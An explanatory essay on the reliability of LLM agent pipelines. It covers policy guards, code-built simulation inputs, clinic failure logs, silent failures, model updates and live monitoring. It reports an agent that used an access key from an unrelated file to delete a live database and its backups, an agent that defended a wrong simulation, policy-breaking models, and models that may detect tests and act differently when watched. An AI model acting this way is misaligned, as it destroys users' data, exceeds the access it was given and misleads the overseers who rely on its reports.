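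The model can write that a user is in Germany, but it can't produce a valid signature for that statement. This is true for any model and any wording of the request, while the 120 clean runs are evidence about only one model. The count also includes as successes runs in which the agent itself declined to negotiate, which didn't test the provider's check.

Grunewald and colleagues ran a second test of 600 runs to test location separately. The users' locations ranged from Hannover to San Francisco, and the providers required users to be in the EU, Germany or the German state of Lower Saxony. The pipeline had to refuse 330 requests, 210 because the user was in the wrong place and 120 because no provider could meet the request. None of the 330 led to a data transfer, which gives an upper bound of 0.9% on the violation rate if the runs are independent.

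The verification agent nevertheless approved three of the 330, or about 1%. The system logs contain no contract or transfer for those three runs, because the provider's software had already rejected the negotiation. The fixed check thus worked when the model's judgment was wrong. If the verification agent had been the only barrier, data might have reached three users who had no right to it. The verification agent uses the same model as the agents it checks, so it may make the same mistakes they do. Grunewald and colleagues plan to add fixed code to evaluate the policies.

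Relying on a model's caution is even riskier when the model doesn't have the facts that a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested this, and each model broke the rule in 54 to 59 of 60 risky cases. Counting only risky cases is right because adding harmless requests would have lowered the violation rate without making any model safer.

### Letting code do the calculation

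Code can also take over part of the task. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a system that does this for simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. An engineer describes the problem in words, a language model writes an input file for the GEOS simulator, and fixed code corrects and completes the file. The system accepts a simulation only if it finishes, its results pass a set of physics checks, and its inputs and outputs match the request.

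They compared four versions of the system on two problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

| Version | Input files with a valid structure | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation, instructions and example files | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Also with code that repairs missing or inconsistent parts | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Also with code that calculates initial states and controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

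In the third version, the simulator could read every file, but the values in them were wrong. For one problem, all ten files failed to reproduce the requested starting pressure and temperature. For the other, nine files set the well pressures wrongly relative to the surrounding rock, and the tenth broke a pressure limit before the simulation started. The fourth version calculates the starting pressure from the fluid's density and sets the well pressures relative to it, so the model no longer has to estimate either.

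Chance can't explain the jump from 0 to 20 successes. But 20 successes are consistent with a true acceptance rate between 83.9% and 100%, and this range applies only to further attempts at the same two problems. Taverniers and colleagues also used both problems while developing the code, and a new problem may need a rule that nobody has written yet.

The code gives the same answer whenever it receives the same parameters, which is a better reason than 20 successes to expect the right pressure next time. But the model still extracts those parameters from the request, and if it misreads a number, the input file will be wrong even if the calculation is correct.

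### A mass balance that holds at the wrong rate

During development, the system produced simulations that obeyed the laws of physics but didn't match the request. The request was to inject 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, then stop and monitor the store until day 3,650. The input files instead injected 10 or 5 kg per second and continued after the stopping date. These simulations still passed the mass-balance check, which tests whether the increase in stored carbon dioxide equals the amount injected:

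$$M(t) - M(0) = \int_0^t q(s)\,ds$$

Here $M$ is the stored mass and $q$ is the injection rate in the input file. In a closed store, a correct simulator satisfies this equation for any injection rate, so the check can't detect a wrong rate. Injecting 10 kg per second for all 3,650 days would store 12.5 times the requested mass.

Taverniers and colleagues responded by having code build the injection schedule and adding checks against the request. One check compares the rate and dates in the file with those in the request. Another requires the stored mass at the stopping date to be within 1% of the requested 252 million kg. Five later runs passed all the checks, but five runs are too few to infer much about the failure rate.

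The researchers also planted one defect in each of seven input files and bypassed the checks that normally run before the simulation. Four simulations stopped at the start and the physics checks caught a fifth, but the other two passed. One of these had a negative density for the solid rock, which the physics checks missed because they cover only the fluid's density. The full system rejects such a file before the simulation starts.

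The other file gave the sealing layer the permeability of the storage layer, so the sealing layer no longer worked as a seal. This did not change the results the system checked over the simulated period. Catching the defect requires comparing each layer's permeability with the request. One existing input check is much too loose to do this, because it passes if any permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value.

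Working simulations often don't match what was requested. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, asked models to write input files for 220 problems on another simulator, MOOSE, and compared them with files written by experts. Of the files that ran to completion, 39% to 56% described a different problem, depending on the model. For the newer GPT-6 Sol, 68% of the files that would run had mismatches. On a subset of problems, 56 of 63 mismatched files gave results that differed from the expert's by more than 1%, as did 6 of 48 files that passed every comparison.

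Asking the agent about a suspicious result may not help. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), an agent's simulation covered a surface with deposited material about 200 times too fast, while its mass balance was almost exact. The agent defended the result all three times someone questioned it.

### What a guarantee by construction covers

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe a guard that checks tool calls against a written policy before they can take effect, and prove that it allows a call only if the policy does. They state that the guarantee against violations holds if the written policy is right, the guard receives accurate facts, and every call that matters goes through it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise says that the guarantees of other such systems depend on a correct policy.

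On customer-service tasks, agents without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect. With the guard, no forbidden calls took effect, and the policy denied 1,613 attempted calls. A judge model flagged 9.7% of the unguarded conversations for breaking the benchmark's rules, and still flagged 5.6% to 6.5% of the guarded ones. Some of the flags on guarded conversations were the judge's mistakes. Others involved rules missing from the written policy, or a false record that the customer had confirmed the action.

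The data-space software that Grunewald and colleagues used can have similar gaps. According to Eclipse Dataspace Components' *Policy Engine* documentation, developers write the functions that evaluate each rule. One sample function confirms that a user has a headquarters credential and then returns "true", with a comment marking where the developer should check that the headquarters is in the EU. Anyone who copied the function without adding that check would admit users with headquarters anywhere. Developers also have to attach each rule to a stage, such as contract negotiation, to avoid unnecessary repeat checks. The software ignores the rule at any stage it isn't attached to.

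Data can also leak through routes the check doesn't cover. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-8642* (2024), a security notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes an optional component in older versions of the software that accepted expired access tokens. The credentials control only who gets the data, so a user could accept a contract for research and then use the data commercially. Grunewald and colleagues deliberately leave use after the negotiation out of scope. Their test network is based on a public demonstration project, and the Eclipse Foundation's *Eclipse Dataspace Hub* page warns that its demonstrators need further hardening before direct use in production.

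A fixed check can make a correct result worse if it enforces the wrong rule. Song and colleagues wrote a program that lists the differences between a simulation file and a specification, then asked models to repair their files using the list. When the specification was the model's own reading of the request, three of seven models produced worse files than when they checked their own work. In many of these cases, the model changed correct parts of the file to match a mistaken specification. When an expert wrote the specification, all four models tested produced better files with the list than by checking their own work.

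Taverniers and colleagues tested a model as a critic to catch violations of rules that no fixed check covers. They prepared 12 pairs of input files, each with one valid file and one that broke such a rule. All 12 defective files passed the fixed checks, and the critic found every defect. But it approved only one of the 12 valid files and sent the rest for human review, so the researchers left it out of the main system.

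Fixed code can also block legitimate work. With the guard that Sankar and colleagues built, success on the customer-service tasks fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the agent learned only that a call had not gone through. It fell to 70.9% when the agent also learned which rule the call had broken, a drop that could be due to chance. In a second benchmark, where the guard let agents read records but not change them, success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

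In the refund pipeline, a payment function could allow one refund per order, up to the order's price. This would prevent double payments and overpayments as long as every payment went through the function. The company could test the function by sending it thousands of forbidden payments without calling a model, and could search the rest of the program for other ways to send money. The company would still need ordinary runs to measure how often the pipeline pays customers who aren't owed a refund. The function would also block the second refund when a customer returned two items from one order on different days, unless the rule allowed for that case.

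## Failure records from systems in use

The log of a pipeline in use follows the operational profile automatically, because it contains the requests that users make and not just those somebody chose for a test. But nobody knows in advance what the right result of a live request is, and the log may record only the failures that raised an error.

### Orders at three clinics

Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026) report a year of failure records in *GraphFlow*, a paper about their company MedFlow's product of the same name. The product carries out workflows that people draw as diagrams. During 2025, three clinics used an early version to arrange tests for cognitive impairment. It ran once for each of 8,728 patients, and 255 of those runs ended in an error.

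| Clinic | Period in 2025 | Runs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (telemedicine) | January–December | 6,987 | 73 | 1.04% |
| Beta (family medicine) | October–December | 102 | 0 | 0% |
| Gamma (one site of a large organisation) | October–December | 1,639 | 182 | 11.1% |
| All three | | 8,728 | 255 | 2.92% |

The workflow diagram in the GraphFlow paper has no steps where a language model decides anything, although the paper is about making AI agents reliable and GraphFlow's design allows such steps. Every day, the software looks for patients over 60 who have an upcoming appointment and haven't had the screening. It orders a screening in the clinic's health record system, texts the patient and waits for the result. If the result is positive, it orders a longer assessment. The 2.92% is therefore the error rate of ordinary automation connected to a medical database.

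The failure record is still useful to anyone planning an agent for the same job, because the agent would face the same obstacles and also make its own mistakes. Some doctors had no permission to place orders in certain departments, and some patient records were duplicates or had disappeared. A test on a clean copy of the database, with full permissions, would probably have missed both problems.

A run counted as complete once the record system had accepted the first order, which doesn't prove that the care was correct. A run would count as a success even if the patient ignored the text message or had never needed the screening. Morris and colleagues say that their figures cover only the ordering step and that the prototype didn't fully track what happened afterwards.

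### The clinic with no errors

If Beta had the overall failure rate of 2.92%, the chance of its clean record would be

$$(1-0.0292)^{102} \approx 4.9\%$$

The upper bound on Beta's error rate after 102 clean runs is just below the average of 2.92%, but the average is a poor standard because Gamma had 19% of the runs and 71% of the errors. The chance of 102 clean runs is about 34% at Alpha's error rate and about six in a million at Gamma's. Beta's record is therefore very strong evidence that its error rate was lower than Gamma's, but almost no evidence that it was lower than Alpha's.

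Beta also attracts attention only because it had no errors. Alpha's log probably contains many error-free stretches of the same length. If its 73 errors were spread at random over 68 blocks of 102 runs, about 23 blocks would have none.

Beta may really have had a lower failure rate than Gamma for reasons unrelated to the software. Morris and colleagues blame Gamma's errors on the complicated permissions of an organisation with many departments, and Beta, a family practice, may have had few permissions to get wrong. In that case, Gamma's record would be a much better guide than Beta's for a hospital deciding whether to buy the software.

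### Incidents that raised no alarm

The clinics' log counts errors that the software detected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines failures that automatic checks missed in a personal-assistant agent that has been running since March 2026. The agent answers messages on WhatsApp and Discord, keeps notes, and sends digests from about 40 scheduled jobs. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 failures that occurred while every automatic indicator looked normal.

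After the last incident, the system had 4,286 unit tests, which test small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which test whether the whole system follows its own rules. These totals include checks that Wu added in response to earlier incidents, so the system had less protection when the study began.

| Kind of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaves differently from the development one | 1 | A command missing from macOS made a protective wrapper report tools as unavailable |
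| The code relies on a false assumption | 4 | Code read a model's reply by line number, so a missing line put the wrong text in the title |
| Software hides an error or removes its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the operator as "Bad Gateway" |
| The system turns bad input into a plausible false report | 4 | Error messages became a news story |
| Someone omits a setup step, or a diagnostic tool fails | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had put it on the schedule |

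The news story began with a malformed character in text from the web, which cut off a request to a model. The program saved the resulting error messages with its research notes. Another model, asked to find themes in the notes, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The user received it as a routine digest. Sending the error messages to a separate channel was enough to prevent this failure.

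The incidents went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the longest, the operating system was blocking both backups to an external disk and the tools Wu used to investigate, and the system recorded the tools' empty output as normal.

Also, 67 of the checks ran no code at all, so they always passed. This went unnoticed for months, until Wu deliberately broke something that a new check was supposed to protect and saw that the check still passed.

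People reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow. Tests found almost none, partly because Wu chose only silent failures, which excludes any that a test caught at once. A more informative review of 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand could have fully caught none of them and would have given partial warning of two. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring. The original checks missed 12 of the incidents because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system.

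The study covers one system, and its operators, Wu and Anthropic's model Claude, classified the incidents themselves. Claude also helped build the system and draft the paper. Wu acknowledges that the study omits failures nobody has noticed, and that another system's user might read the output less carefully. The 22 incidents don't give a failure rate, because Wu doesn't report the number of runs and one incident can include many failures. For example, the blocked backup counts as one incident but failed about 60 times if it ran every night.

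### What changes after testing

A product can get worse even when the model's name stays the same. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traces complaints about its coding agent to three changes in March and April 2026. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of testing revealed no problems with the instruction, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction.

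The third change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept losing the record of why it had taken earlier actions. The change passed human and automated reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. A harness that starts a fresh session for each run and never pauses for an hour couldn't have triggered the bug, however many runs it completed. User reports led Anthropic to all three problems, though the company at first found those reports hard to distinguish from ordinary complaints.

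Companies that rent a model have even less control. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers can change a model's weights, safety policies and servers while customers keep using the same address. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes developers who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently, although no update had been announced. Reports on developer forums took about a week to reveal the change. An alert that counts errors won't detect such a change, because the new replies are still valid.

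Tools and data change as well. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a legal agent whose database receives outdated case law in a faulty update. The agent then cites rulings that no longer apply, although its model and prompt have not changed. A new tool can also allow new kinds of failure. If the refund pipeline could not cancel orders during its test, the 300 successes are no evidence that it will cancel only the right ones once it can.

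New users can raise the failure rate without any change to the software. If Alpha's runs and errors were spread evenly over the year, the three clinics had a combined error rate of about 5.7% from October to December, almost twice the rate for the whole year. The increase would come entirely from Gamma joining.

Longer tasks give a pipeline more chances to fail. Morris and colleagues calculate that if each order succeeds 97.08% of the time, a workflow that needs five orders would succeed about 86% of the time, and one that needs ten about 74%. They note that this assumes failures are independent and occur at equal rates. Using each clinic's own rate gives 79% for ten orders. The true figure could be higher, because a doctor without permission would fail on all ten orders. If all errors were like that, a workflow of ten orders would hardly fail more often than a single order.

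### When to test again

Pan and colleagues' rule is to retest whatever a change affects. If the refund company switches to a new model, it has to repeat all 300 runs. If it changes only the tool that issues refunds, runs that ended in a correct refusal may still count. If it starts selling in another country, the record remains valid for existing customers but doesn't cover customers there.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) calls for suspending an agent after any change of model version until it passes validation again. That seems sensible for an agent that can do serious harm, but it requires knowing that the version has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes written rules for what the model must do, such as producing valid data, and an automatic gate that blocks any update that breaks them.

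*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a new set that differs from it. It also suggests measuring how often the outcome changes between version $t$ and the next:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to a person. If the refund company repeats 300 requests and 12 outcomes change, $D$ is about 4%. The company should also run the old version twice, because nine outcomes might change by chance alone. $D$ does not count a refund that changes from the right amount to the wrong one, because both outcomes are payments. *RADE* therefore pairs it with a check of whether the answers are correct.

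A short retest is enough to detect severe damage. Suppose one update in ten damages the pipeline, which otherwise fails on 0.1% of runs. If a damaged pipeline fails 5% of the time, 60 clean runs reduce the chance that the latest update did damage from 10% to about 0.5%. If it fails only 0.5% of the time, the same 60 runs reduce that chance only to 8%. Detecting such small damage takes a much longer test or evidence from use.

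### Monitoring live runs

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for NIST. They conclude that pre-release tests are valuable but can't account for the variety of real use. They also mention evidence that some models can detect a test, which raises the suspicion that those models behave differently in use. There is no settled method to replace pre-release tests. They list detecting gradual change as an unsolved problem and how often to monitor as an open question.

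The refund company could start by checking 20 randomly chosen refund requests a day against the correct decision and the bank's records. If the failure rate rose to 2%, the company would have a 94% chance of finding at least one failure within a week. If the rate rose only to 0.1%, the chance would be 13%. A month of checks without a failure would put an upper bound of 0.5% on the failure rate for the requests customers had actually sent.

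The company should calculate the rate separately for the period since the last known change. If 100,000 runs without a failure were followed by 1,000 with a 5% failure rate, the lifetime success rate would still be above 99.9%. Unannounced changes are harder to date, so it also makes sense to repeat a small fixed test every night and watch for shifts in the length and content of replies, as *Evaluation Blindness* recommends.

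Releasing a change to a small share of users first limits the damage and lets developers compare it with the old version on the same days. Anthropic now plans gradual releases and longer trial periods for changes that might make its agent less capable. It will also have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers get.

### Small losses and destroyed records

How much testing and monitoring a pipeline needs depends on what its failures cost. If failure type $k$ has probability $p_k$ and costs $c_k$, then

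$$\text{expected loss per run} = \sum_k p_k\,c_k$$

Suppose two pipelines each fail on 0.1% of runs, so they are equally likely to pass 300 runs without a failure. In the first, each failure costs 10 dollars, for an expected loss of one cent per run. In the second, each failure destroys customer records worth 500,000 dollars, for an expected loss of 500 dollars per run.

A one-in-1,000 chance of losing 10 dollars and a one-in-50-million chance of losing 500,000 dollars both cost one cent per run on average. A small company could easily pay 10 dollars now and then but might not survive losing 500,000. Testing can't realistically show that the larger loss is that rare, because a 95% upper bound of one in 50 million would take about 150 million runs without a failure.

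Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a destructive failure at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, using Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the software when it had a problem with its login details. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, it found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage at the cloud provider Railway that held the live database. A single call deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds, and Railway's system didn't ask for confirmation.

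Crane said that customers lost reservations and that some couldn't find records for people arriving to collect their cars. Railway later said it had restored the data. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking. As Live Science points out, a model generates such a statement from the conversation, so its explanation is weak evidence of why the deletion happened.

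Crane had given the agent explicit safety rules and chosen what he considered the best model available. Earlier successes would have been poor evidence against this failure unless they included runs where the agent had both a login problem and access to a working key. A key without permission to delete storage would have blocked this call whatever the agent decided. Separate backups would have made the loss much smaller, though they wouldn't have prevented the deletion. If they cut a loss from $500,000 to $500, keeping the expected loss to one cent per run would require a failure rate of at most one in 50,000, which about 150,000 clean runs could support.
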